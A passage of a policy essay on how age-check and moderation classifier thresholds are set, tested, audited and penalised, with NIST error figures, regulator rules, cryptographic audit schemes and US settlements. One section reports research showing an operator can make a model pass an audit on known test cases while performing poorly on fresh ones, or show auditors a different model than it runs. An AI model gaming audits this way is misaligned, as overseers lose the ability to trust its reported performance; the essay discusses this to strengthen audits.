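Torsten Wilholt (2009) offers a defence of fixed numbers that works even if the authority is no wiser than the operator. *Bias and Values in Scientific Research* discusses industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that mimics oestrogen. Some studies that found no harm used a strain of rat that responds only weakly to oestrogen. If Rudner is right that every researcher must rely on some values to decide how much evidence is enough, it is hard to say what distinguishes the biased researchers from the rest. Wilholt answers that they broke the shared conventions of their field. Conventions such as the 5% significance level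 are partly arbitrary, but they let people rely on strangers' results without first finding out what those strangers wanted to be true.

On this view, a common challenge age of 25 can be useful even if 24 or 26 would have been just as good, because an operator cannot quietly lower it after seeing what it costs. An operator that wants to be strict also no longer has to worry about losing customers to a lenient rival, provided the rival must obey the same rule.

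Conventions can arise without a state, however. British alcohol retailers adopted a voluntary policy called Challenge 25, under which staff ask for proof of age from anyone who looks younger than 25, and the Scottish Parliament later made such a policy compulsory. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a challenge age of 25 has become standard online where the legal limit is 18. The rat studies also show how people can follow a convention while defeating its purpose through other choices. For example, an operator that has to use a challenge age of 25 can still choose software that overestimates teenagers' ages.

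### A challenge age in figures

Suppose a program's estimates form a bell curve around each person's true age, with a standard deviation of 3 years. The average error, ignoring its direction, is then about 2.4 years. That is slightly optimistic for 2024, when Hanaoka and colleagues found average errors of 2.3 to 5.1 years for people aged 18 to 24 in NIST's first round, depending on the program and the photographs.

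If age estimates for 17-year-olds follow a bell curve centred on 17 with a standard deviation of 3 years, a challenge age of 18 is a third of a standard deviation above 17, and 37% of 17-year-olds pass. A challenge age of 25 is 2.67 standard deviations above 17, and only 0.4% pass.

| Challenge age | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds challenged | 30-year-olds challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 25% | under 0.1% |
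| 21 | 9% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 23 | 2.3% | 84% | 1% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 95% | 5% |
| 28 | 0.01% | 99.6% | 25% |

With no margin, the check hardly works against 17-year-olds. With a seven-year margin, it stops nearly all of them but also challenges 95% of 20-year-olds. For people that young, face estimation is then little more than a step before an identity check.

The table also shows how many more adults are challenged for each additional minor stopped. With 1,000 people of each of the three ages, raising the challenge age from 21 to 23 stops 68 more minors and challenges 219 more adults, or about three adults per minor. The ratio is about eight adults per minor when going from 23 to 25, and about 67 when going from 25 to 28. Two people who agree completely about the software can therefore still disagree about the challenge age, because someone who thinks a missed minor is nine times as bad as a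 needless challenge should stop at 25, while someone who thinks it is five times as bad should stop at 23.

With the same errors, 9% of 14-year-olds pass when the challenge age is 18, but only about 0.1% pass when it is 23. If the aim is mainly to protect younger teenagers, a smaller margin provides most of the protection.

Age-estimation software can err consistently in one direction for the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues ran six programs on photographs that the artist Noah Kalina took of himself daily over many years. All six overestimated his age, typically by around five years. A 17-year-old whose age the software overestimated by five years on average would pass a challenge age of 25 about 16% of the time, instead of 0.4%.

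The estimates of Kalina's age also varied considerably from one day to the next, although the pose and the camera hardly changed. A person who fails once may therefore pass on a second try. If a service allowed three attempts and the errors were independent, the share of 17-year-olds who passed with a challenge age of 23 would rise from 2.3% to 6.7%. If a rule fixes the challenge age but not the number of attempts, the operator can easily be lenient by allowing more attempts.

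### What NIST's tests have found

NIST measures the share of 17-year-olds whose age the software estimates at 25 or older. Its main figure averages the rates across both sexes and six regions of birth, using photographs from immigration offices. In May 2024, the rate ranged from 4.7% for a prototype from Incode to 35.3% for one from Neurotechnology. Even the Incode prototype's rate was about 12 times what the bell curve predicts. If Neurotechnology's estimates had a standard deviation of 3 years, a rate of 35.3% would mean that its average estimate for a 17-year-old was nearly 24.

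The best result then improved quickly. The French firm Idemia entered in September 2024, and Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reported a rate of 2.4% for its first prototype. By late August 2025, the updated report by Hanaoka and colleagues covered 33 prototypes, including older versions from the same firms. Idemia's second prototype had the lowest rate, 1.9%, and one from Hangzhuo AIlu had the highest, 52.2%. The median prototype let through 7.8%, and 15 of the 33 let through more than a tenth. In the May 2026 update, the lowest rate was Dermalog's 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point according to Biometric Update, so the lowest rate had hardly changed since the previous summer.

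Lawmakers have more reason to care about the spread in miss rates than about the record. Two operators could both truthfully announce a challenge age of 25 while one let through 2% of 17-year-olds and the other let through more than half.

The averages also hide large differences between groups. Neurotechnology's first prototype passed 84% of 17-year-old men born in West Africa and 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. Idemia's second prototype passed about 3% of the first group and 0% of the second. Most of the prototypes estimated women's ages less accurately than men's. Yoti's third prototype passed about 11% of 17-year-old women born in East Africa, compared with about 1% of the men. An authority that sets a limit has to make another value judgement about whether it applies to the average or to the group with the worst result.

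Results also depend on the type of photograph. NIST also used webcam pictures of travellers at the US border, where the light and the angle of the head vary more. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* (2024) reported first-round rates on these of 13.0% for the best prototype, from Unissey, and 33.0% for the worst, from Dermalog. Neither firm had come first or last on the office photographs. In a later round, Idemia had the lowest rate on both kinds of picture, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. But after NIST refreshed its results in July 2026, Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, found that rankings still changed with the weight given to each age, the demographic group, the image resolution and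 the threshold.

### Regulators with a number and regulators without one

Germany's Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM) has come close to fixing a challenge age. The German states' treaty on the subject requires operators to keep pornography from minors but sets no margin of error. The KJM assesses individual age-check systems against that duty. It first accepted face estimation in 2022, with a five-year margin, so the software had to judge a visitor to be at least 23. Because the margin is set in the assessment of a system and not in the treaty, the KJM can revise it as the software changes.

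In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires services that carry pornography to use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. The regulator, Ofcom, takes this to mean that the checks must be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. In January 2025 it listed facial age estimation among the methods that could qualify and ruled out asking users to state their own age. Ofcom chose not to set a minimum accuracy rate, partly because independent testing was still developing. An operator that falls short risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it has to decide for itself how many missed minors would be too many.

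Australia's standard is looser still. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In its guidance, the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, does not prescribe a technology or an error rate, but it treats self-declared age alone as insufficient and encourages platforms to combine several checks. The law also bars platforms from making government identification the only way to prove age.

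A challenge age has a practical drawback when the legal line is 16. Rijo reports Ofcom's view that current methods separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. With the errors in the worked example, the challenge age would have to be 23 for only 0.4% of 15-year-olds to pass. That would send nearly every user aged 16 to 18 to a second check, and many of them have no driving licence or credit card.

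British gambling regulation is a clear example of a threshold set by a public authority. Online gambling companies must check public records, such as bankruptcies and court judgments for unpaid debt, for signs of financial trouble once a customer's deposits, minus withdrawals, exceed a set amount in 30 days. That amount was £500 for the rule's first six months and has been £150 since 28 February 2025. The companies' incentive is similar to that of an age classifier's operator, because customers who lose more than they can afford bring in revenue until someone intervenes.

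The £150 trigger needs no test set, because a pound means the same at every company and an inspector can see from the account records whether the company ran the check when it should have. But the trigger is crude. Most people who deposit £150 in a month are in no financial trouble, while someone can deposit £700 across five companies, £140 at each, without triggering a check. The trigger also determines only when a company must check a customer. The company still largely decides what to do about a customer with debts.

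A challenge age resembles the gambling trigger because both use familiar units, years and pounds. But the company chooses the software that estimates a user's age, whereas the amount in pounds does not depend on a software estimate.

A fixed number makes a breach easier to prove than a vague standard does, so a smaller fine can have the same effect. If the law asks only for reasonable steps, the regulator must argue each case. An operator that expects the regulator to win only half the time faces half the expected fine, and the threshold that suits it best becomes more lenient. A vague standard still has two advantages. It allows the regulator to object to extra attempts, weak appeals or poor software, which a challenge age does not cover. It also gives operators no legal minimum to settle for, whereas a service that would have used a challenge age of 28 may lower it to 25 if the law fixes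 that number.

### Fixing an error rate

If the same challenge age can mean a pass rate of 2% or 52%, the authority could fix the pass rate and let the challenge age vary. The table applies a 2% limit to some of the prototypes in Hanaoka and colleagues' August 2025 report and gives the lowest of NIST's four challenge ages (22, 25, 28 and 31) at which each prototype meets it. The figures for minors are weighted towards older teenagers, as before, and those for adults weight every age from 18 to 71 equally.

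| Prototype | Challenge age needed | Minors who pass | Adults challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, second | 22 | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| Yoti, third | 25 | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| Unissey | 28 | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| Neurotechnology, first | 31 | 1.6% | 30.8% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | none of the four | 4.3% at 31 | 19.6% at 31 |

Under this rule, an operator with more accurate software annoys fewer adult customers, which gives it a reason to improve accuracy. A fixed challenge age gives a much weaker incentive. With a challenge age of 25, even perfect software would challenge everyone from 18 to 24, which is seven of the 54 adult ages in NIST's average, or 13%. Idemia's second prototype already challenges 14.0% at that setting, so further improvement could lower the share of adults challenged by only about one percentage point. Software that overestimates young people's ages also challenges fewer adults, which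 makes it more attractive to an operator.

A limit on the error rate also copes better with improving software, though it too goes out of date. If a legislature had allowed at most 5% of 17-year-olds to pass a challenge age of 25 in May 2024, only Incode's prototype would have complied. By August 2025 eight prototypes would have, so a very demanding limit would have become fairly ordinary. Regular testing makes it possible to revise a limit in time. NIST treated its 2014 evaluation of age software as a one-time effort, but its current one stays open to new entries. Hanaoka (2025) cautioned in *FATE*, a slide presentation on the tests, that accuracy changes over time.

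Shire and Kim's experiments show that a software update could change the meaning of a legal threshold of, say, 0.10 on a classifier's score overnight. A legal limit on the classifier's errors would at least oblige the operator to measure them again after an update.

Measuring error rates requires a common test. NIST withholds its test photographs from vendors so they cannot train their software on them. Its immigration set has about 1.05 million photographs of 802,000 people. However, NIST does not test whether make-up or a printed photograph can fool the software, and selfies taken at home differ from pictures taken by officials in an immigration office. NIST recommends no threshold and sets no minimum accuracy, reasoning that different uses have different needs. A regulator that used its tests would have to set both itself.

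A set of photographs cannot test a classifier like ChatGPT's, which predicts age from behaviour. The regulator would need accounts whose holders' ages it knew, and it would probably have to get them from the operator. An authority that wanted to fix a number for such a classifier today would therefore depend on the company it was trying to constrain. It might do better to examine how the company chose its threshold, as bank supervisors do with software that flags possible money laundering.

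Differences in base rates are harder to deal with. Suppose the errors are those of the worked example, and that all the minors who visit two services are 17 and all the adults are 30. On one service, 300 of every 1,000 visitors are minors, and raising the challenge age from 23 to 25 inconveniences about five adults for each extra minor it stops. On the other, only 10 in 1,000 are minors, and the same change inconveniences about 200 adults for each extra minor. Somebody who thinks a missed minor is nine times as bad as a needless challenge should want 25 on the first service but not on the second, so a single national number would be wrong for one of them.

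An authority could set different limits for pornography sites and general discussion forums, for example, although it would then have to keep track of who uses each service. Or it could defend the uniform rule as fair, because each 17-year-old has the same chance of being stopped on every service, however many adults use it. That is a respectable position, but a legislature that takes it should state that it is giving up the aim of minimising total harm.

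The other serious difficulty is the harm to adults who fail a face check. Most are in their early twenties, and some have no suitable document or, for understandable privacy reasons, do not want to give one to a website. Discord, a chat service, said in October 2025 that attackers who broke into a supplier's systems might have obtained photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted for age-related appeals. If each challenge carries a similar risk, B, the harm from a false alarm, is larger than the word "inconvenience" suggests, and the best challenge age is lower. Lighter second checks, such as a query to the user's mobile phone company, reduce the harm. The firms that sell second checks earn more when the challenge age goes up, so a regulator should be careful about taking their advice on it.

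A limit on missed minors alone would not protect these adults, since an operator could meet it by demanding documents from everybody. To protect both groups, an authority must also limit the share of adults who are challenged. If it allowed at most 2% of minors to pass and at most 10% of adults to face a challenge, five of the 33 prototypes in NIST's August 2025 report would have met both limits at one of the four challenge ages: two from Yoti and one each from Idemia, Incode and ROC. Some would have qualified only narrowly. Idemia's prototype passed 1.5% of minors, with a margin of error of 0.8 points, so a repeat of the test could have put it over the limit.

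## The case for an independent check on the operator's choice

A limit on both kinds of error works only if somebody can measure the errors, and for a classifier like ChatGPT's the operator holds nearly all the data. One response is to have the operator propose a threshold and explain it, and have an independent body check the explanation, the errors and the live service. Drug regulation works similarly, in that a manufacturer proposes a dose and submits its trial data, and a regulator decides whether the drug may go on sale. Supporters of this middle view want to use what the operator knows without having to take its word.

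### Four separate powers

Independent oversight of a threshold can involve any of four powers: setting the number, approving it, verifying that the service uses it, and publishing it. OpenAI holds all four over ChatGPT's age classifier, and its announcements give no number. In British gambling, a public authority sets and publishes the £150 trigger, and inspectors can verify that companies apply it. Germany's KJM approves age-check systems that others design. NIST publishes error rates for prototypes but has no power over which threshold a live service uses.

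The powers to verify, approve and publish a threshold each do little without the others. An auditor who can only verify might confirm that a service uses its declared threshold of 0.50, even though that threshold misses 56 of the 100 minors in the 1,000-account example. A regulator that approves a threshold of 0.10 but never checks it afterwards cannot tell whether the service uses it. Publishing the threshold lets parents and advertisers compare services, which may raise the operator's expected penalty for a missed case, but without verification they have to trust that the published number is true.

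Approving a threshold can easily turn into setting it. If the checker may reject any proposal without giving a reason, the operator will keep proposing numbers until it finds the one the checker wants. To prevent this, the rules could let the checker reject a threshold only if it does not follow from the operator's stated reasons, if the predicted errors are wrong, or if the operator weighs the two errors in a way the law forbids. Suppose a legislature decides that a missed minor must count for between 5 and 20 times as much as a wrongly stopped adult. With a calibrated score, the operator could then choose any threshold from about 0.05 to 0.17.

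Choosing that range is a value judgement, so the middle view requires a public authority to choose it, even if the operator sets the threshold. Without such a range, an auditor can verify and publish the operator's choice but has no good basis for approving it.

### From declaration to live service

A full scheme begins with a written declaration. The operator in the example would state its threshold (0.10), the weight it gives each error (1 for a wrongly stopped adult and 9 for a missed minor) and the errors it expects (16 of 100 minors missed and 116 of 900 adults wrongly stopped). It would also describe what happens to flagged accounts.

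The checker can compare these statements before it sees any data. An operator that declared those weights and a threshold of 0.50 would contradict itself. It could fix this by declaring equal weights, but it would then have to tell a regulator, and perhaps its users' parents, that missing a minor is no worse than wrongly stopping an adult. Operators today rarely have to state their priorities so plainly.

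Next, the checker measures the errors on cases that the operator did not choose. An operator's own records are a poor test, even if nobody has tampered with them, because they largely omit the minors the classifier missed. The minors it knows about are mostly those whom the classifier caught, whose parents complained or who gave their real age. For face estimation, a testing body can hold back a set of photographs, as NIST does. For a classifier that uses behaviour, the checker could recruit families who agree to reveal the true ages behind their accounts. It would then request scores for those accounts mixed in with many others, so that the operator could not tell which were the test.

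If the checker found that the service missed 30 of 100 recruited minors instead of the declared 16, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The operator would have to lower the threshold, improve the classifier or defend a new declaration. The test also has to include adults, to measure how often the service mistakes them for minors. For harmful content, the checker also needs its own people to label the examples, because the operator's instructions to its raters affect how many misses they find.

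The operator must then log every change, with the date, the old and new settings, the reason, the person responsible and the expected effect on both kinds of error. The log has to include software changes, because a log of thresholds alone would not show the kind of drift that Shire and Kim found after model updates. A fuller log would also have helped outsiders judge Anthropic's August 2026 changes to its biology classifier, by showing the share of dangerous requests that the old and new versions missed on the same test.

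Regulators would do better to let the operator make any change immediately, require a report within a few days and let the checker order a reversal than to require approval before each change. Waiting for approval would stop the operator from responding quickly, which is one of the main advantages of leaving the choice to it. This would be a problem even if only changes to a more lenient threshold had to wait. If a faulty update locked out thousands of adults, the operator would have to leave them locked out until the checker replied.

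Finally, the checker compares the live service with the operator's declaration. If the operator declares a threshold of 0.10 but acts only at 0.50, it still treats 850 of the 1,000 accounts as declared, and only the 150 that score 0.20 or 0.40 differently. A random sample of 20 accounts would include at least one of these 150 about 96% of the time, so a checker who can see both the scores and the outcomes needs only a small sample to find a large deviation.

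The checker should look at what finally happened to each account. If an operator's reviewers never reach most of the flagged accounts, many minors get through even though the operator applied its declared threshold correctly. A checker that looked only at the classifier's output would pass that operator.

### Proving which model and threshold are in use

An operator may refuse to let an outsider inspect its classifier, or may show the auditor one version and run another. Cryptography can help with both problems. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains the two main tools with the example of an insurance company that uses a secret model to decide claims.

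With a cryptographic commitment, the company computes a short code from the model and a random number, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the company cannot later produce a different model that matches it. *FairProof* (2024) uses this method to bind a company to its model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, while keeping them secret.

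An operator could commit to its threshold in the same way. A threshold written to two decimal places has only 101 possible values, so without the random number anyone could compute the code for each value and see which one matched.

The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An audit could combine the two. The operator commits to its classifier and threshold before the checker sends the test cases. The operator then runs the classifier on them and reports how many minors it missed and how many adults it stopped, with a proof that the committed classifier and threshold produced those results. The checker learns the error rates but never sees the classifier. Once the service is live, the operator can attach a similar proof to a decision, showing that the committed classifier's score was above or below the committed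 threshold.

Proofs about live decisions prevent a provider from using one model with its auditor and another with its customers. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a scheme that does this and also checks that the difference in outcomes between groups of customers stays below a public limit.

Even when the cryptography works as intended, these proofs show only how a model performed on a particular test. Luck and colleagues showed that if a company knows the test cases in advance, its model can pass an audit with over 99% accuracy yet be less than 30% accurate on fresh cases of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly open to this cheating. Their remedy is to use test data that is independent of both the model and its training data, so the operator has to commit before the checker reveals the cases, and the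 checker needs new cases for each audit.

A proof covers only the step from the classifier's input to its decision. If ChatGPT's classifier received an incomplete record of when an account was active, the proof would still be valid, and the user could not tell. A proof would not detect accounts that never went through the classifier, or flagged accounts that were let back in after an easy appeal. It also cannot show that 0.10 was a reasonable threshold to commit to.

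Speed is another limit. *FairZK* (2025) produced a proof about the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a similar proof for a safety classifier with eight billion parameters would take about 16 hours. An operator could run such a proof after each update but not for every message.

The operator could commit to each decision as it makes it and later prove only that a random sample, picked by the checker, followed the declared rule. If 1% of decisions broke the rule, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

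If an inspector can look at the settings and the records, doing so takes much less work than using cryptography. Cryptography is more useful when the operator will not grant access, or when the public has reason to distrust both the inspector and the operator.

### What current and coming duties cover

Four audit or certification arrangements could in principle be used to check thresholds. They differ in which companies they cover and in what the auditor has to look at.

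| Arrangement | Who is covered | What the auditor assesses | Does it reach thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Compliance with the Act, every year | Indirectly, through error rates and risk assessments |
| ISO/IEC 27566-1 | Age-check systems whose owners seek certification | Whether the system has the characteristics in the standard | For age checks, but with no minimum accuracy |
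| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier AI developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Compliance with the law, every year from 2028 | Only for catastrophic risks |
| White House accord | Six US companies | Whether internal controls work | Possibly, for a few severe risks |

For ordinary content moderation, the Digital Services Act comes closest to an independent check. It requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to users, including minors. Their auditors check compliance with these duties, and the platforms publish the audit reports with confidential material removed. An auditor can therefore question how a platform arrived at its error rate.

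But the Act does not specify which error rate to report. A platform could report only its precision, which in the example is higher at the lenient threshold. An auditor could confirm the figure, and readers would conclude that the lenient service was more accurate. The European Commission could largely fix this by requiring platforms to also estimate the share of harmful items they miss.

ISO/IEC 27566-1, an international standard, provides a framework for describing and assessing age-assurance systems, including their performance, privacy and security. It does not set a minimum accuracy or a challenge age. A certificate may also belong to the software supplier, in which case it does not show which challenge age a website has chosen or how many attempts the website allows.

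When the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, no other US state had required third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The developers it covers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and from 1 January 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill also sets rules for the auditor's access and for the publication of results.

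Because the law concerns catastrophic risk, its audits have no reason to cover age classifiers or filters for fraudulent adverts. They could cover the classifiers that block dangerous questions about biology, but how much they reveal will depend on what each developer writes in its framework. An auditor can test a developer's promise that a classifier will catch 95% of dangerous requests, but if the developer promises only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor can do little more than confirm that some exist. A developer that wants an easy audit therefore has a reason to be vague.

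The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and has four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The risks it names include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. It does not single out children's access to adult services, although two signatories, Meta and OpenAI, earn money from adverts and have to work out which of their users are minors.

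Auditing whether a control works is more useful than auditing whether a company followed its own policy. But whether a classifier works well depends on what error rate is acceptable, and each company can choose its own rate. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce the accord.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the hiring deadline comes first, there is a risk that a company will ask its new auditor to help write the standards that the auditor will later apply.

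Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that an assessor who helped design a company's controls deserves scrutiny when it reports on them. She also pointed out that the accord defines neither independence nor the qualifications an auditor needs. Desai runs Schellman, which sells assessments of this kind and so stands to gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out. Under all four arrangements, the company being checked normally pays the checker, which is also a conflict of interest.

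### Objections to outside checks

Proper testing is expensive. A checker needs roughly 750 minors of known age to measure a miss rate of about 2% to within one percentage point. On a service where 1% of users are minors, finding that many at random would mean establishing the ages of 75,000 people. The largest companies can afford this, but Desai warned that costly assessments could shut out smaller developers.

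Small services often buy their age checks from a supplier, so one test of the supplier's software could serve many of them. An inspector would then only have to check each service's settings and what it does with the people it flags. The shared test would be less exact than separate tests, because the services have different users. Exempting small services would be cheaper still, but a small pornography site may have more to gain from the minors its check misses than a large discussion forum does.

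Companies also object that an audit would expose trade secrets. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial solution, ZkAudit, which lets outsiders check properties of a model without seeing its parameters or training data, though it does reveal the architecture (the general design of the network). The threshold itself has little value as a secret, because a competitor with a different classifier could not use it. President Trump has said that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily. That complexity matters for some audits, but a checker can count a classifier's errors without understanding how it reaches its scores.

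Publishing the threshold could help people evade the classifier, though other information would usually help them more. A fraudulent advertiser who learns that a service acts at a score of 0.10 gains little without also finding out how an advert would score. Keeping the threshold secret would be pointless if the error weights were published, because anyone can calculate 0.10 from weights of 1 and 9.

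Other details are more dangerous to publish. Someone who knows that an account faces suspension only at the 17th violation can commit 16 without being suspended, and a teenager who knows which habits make an account look young can avoid them. Operators could give these details to the checker in confidence and publish the weights and the error rates.

Keeping an audit focused on errors instead of paperwork is harder. An auditor can confirm that a company has a policy on thresholds, that an executive signed it and that the log is complete, while the service misses 56 of 100 minors. Desai warned that customers might mistake a narrow assessment for a broader endorsement. An audit of paperwork could be worse than none if it reassured parents and regulators who would otherwise have asked more questions.

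This would be less likely if every audit report on a classifier had to state how many missed cases and false alarms the auditor found in its own test, and where the test cases came from. An auditor who had only read documents would have to leave those entries blank.

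## The case for making missed cases cost more

If an auditor finds that a service misses 30 of 100 minors after declaring 16, somebody still has to decide how much the operator should pay. Supporters of heavier liability think this decision matters most. They argue that if the operator had to pay for the victim's full harm in every missed case, it would choose close to the best threshold for everyone, and nobody else would have to choose or approve one.

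A penalty for missed cases can also cover more failures than a rule about the threshold does. A fixed challenge age still lets the operator allow extra attempts, and a limit on the classifier's errors doesn't cover accounts that are flagged but never reviewed. If the operator pays for every minor who ends up in the adult service, it loses money in both cases, so it has a reason to fix weaknesses that no regulator has noticed.

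### How penalties move the threshold

The operator's own threshold is r/L, where r is its revenue from a case and L is the penalty it expects for a miss. The table shows how that threshold changes with the size of the fine and the chance of paying it, for the 1,000 accounts from the first example, with r = 1 and a harm of 9 to each missed minor.

| Fine per missed minor | Chance of paying | L | Operator's threshold | Minors missed | Adults wrongly stopped |
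|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 9 | 0.11 | 16 | 116 |
| 9 | 50% | 4.5 | 0.22 | 36 | 36 |
| 9 | 20% | 1.8 | 0.56 | 56 | 6 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | never blocks | 100 | 0 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 | 0.11 | 16 | 116 |

A fine equal to the harm works only if the operator is certain to pay it. An operator that expects to pay half the time misses more than twice as many minors as one that is certain to pay, and an operator that expects to pay one time in ten makes the most money with the classifier off. The usual remedy is to set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of paying, which gives the fine of 90 in the last row. Economists defend punitive damages for the same reason.

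The operator never blocks while L is below r, so raising L from 0.2 to 0.9 would increase its bill from 20 to 90 without stopping any minors. Norring (2026), whose son died after buying a counterfeit pill from a dealer he met on Snapchat, told a US Senate subcommittee that the largest companies treat regulatory fines as "simply a cost of doing business". Meta's staff compared expected fines with revenue from scam adverts.

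Courts can also make a company surrender what it earned from its misses. This does little on its own, because an operator that hands back the revenue from every minor it missed is no worse off than if it had blocked them, and it keeps the revenue from adults with the same scores. Surrender is more useful on top of a fine. If the operator is certain to pay a fine of 1, L only equals r, but adding surrender raises L to 2 and lowers the threshold to 0.50. With a fine of 9 instead, L is 10 and the threshold is exactly 0.10, the best one for everyone in the example, because the revenue from an adult happens to equal the harm of a wrongful block.

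A penalty affects the threshold only if it grows with the number of missed cases. A company that has agreed to pay a billion dollars next year, whatever its classifier does, has the same L as before. The payment may compensate past victims, but it changes future decisions only if the company expects new misses to bring new claims.

A company also cannot pay more than it has. If missing a request for help with a biological weapon could lead to a trillion dollars of damage, a developer worth a hundred billion could pay for at most a tenth of it. Liability therefore works better for frequent, moderate harms than for catastrophes.

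### The American verdicts and settlements

For years, US law kept L low for social media companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Norring testified that Snapchat executives told bereaved parents in 2021 that Section 230 made suing impossible. Plaintiffs have since reached juries by arguing that the companies' own designs and statements caused the harm.

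Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles returned verdicts against Meta on 24 and 25 March 2026 (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for hiding the full extent of the harm its apps did to mental health. A judge later added $567 million and ordered the company to take measures to protect its youngest users (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The trial judge let the $6 million award stand (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

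Most of the later cases settled. Snap, YouTube, TikTok and then Meta settled with a Kentucky school district in May. Claims Journal (2026) cited an estimate that similar suits by other districts exposed the companies to almost $400 billion in theoretical liability. In the second Los Angeles trial, Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap settled with two teenagers in November, after the trial began (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026)).

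The largest order, on a different matter, came in October 2026, when a New Mexico judge told Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users. The case arose from the use of their data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reported that the jury had counted 43,899,720 violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. The maximum was therefore $219 billion, but the judge set the penalty at about $570 per violation.

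The judgment was not about missed minors, but counting each violation separately makes a penalty grow with the number of violations. Suppose an operator earned $60 from each account and had to pay $570 for each minor it missed. Its threshold would be 0.11. If it expected to pay for only one in ten missed minors, its expected penalty for each would be $57, less than the $60 it earned from the account, so it would block nobody.

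Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states is the most relevant to thresholds. Four states had sought $1.4 trillion (Richardson, 2026, *States seek $1.4 trillion -- yes, trillion -- from Meta*). Eight days after the trial opened, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general for up to about $17 billion over ten years, about 1.2% of the amount the four states had sought. Meta denied the allegations.

ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* describes the settlement's limits on the share of teenagers Meta may mistake for adults. Both the settlement and NIST use the term "false positives" for these errors.

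| Age of user | Methods bought from a supplier, within a year | Meta's own methods, year one | Meta's own methods, year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 16 and 17 | 10% | 14% | 10% |

A method bought from a supplier faces a stricter limit for younger teenagers, but if it passes outside certification and Meta runs it as tested, Meta is presumed to have complied under the settlement. Meta gets no such presumption for its own methods. The limits don't count teenagers who cheat the check, for instance by using an older sibling's face, so these terms give Meta less reason to make cheating difficult.

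The threat of liability thus produced fixed error rates and an independent auditor, which people who distrust operators ask for, but it did not put a price on each miss. Meta put the full package, including a separate deal with Texas, at about $18 billion. Around $12.7 billion goes to the participating jurisdictions, and $5.3 billion depends on what Meta's rivals do. Neither amount depends on how many teenagers Meta misses. Fortune (2026) described the payment as effectively a 1% tax. A 1% tax on all revenue would lower r from 1 to 0.99 and move a threshold of 0.50 to 0.495.

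The error limits could matter more, because a court can enforce them for ten years. But JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that only the participating governments and courts can enforce them, and a parent whose child Meta misses gets no new right to sue. The auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding, according to Tech Policy Press, although Meta must plan how to correct any material weakness.

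It is too early to know whether any of this has improved detection, because the first limits give Meta a year to comply. Meta had already introduced Teen Accounts, which apply protections automatically, in 2024, the year after 33 states sued it. This timing fits the idea that lawsuits make companies more cautious, but Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) presents the accounts as the result of its work with parents and experts. We also cannot tell from the launch date how many teenagers the company was missing.

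### Who pays for fraud in Britain and the EU

British banks face a penalty much closer to the theory. Since 7 October 2024 they have had to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, whether or not they suspected anything, unless the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud.

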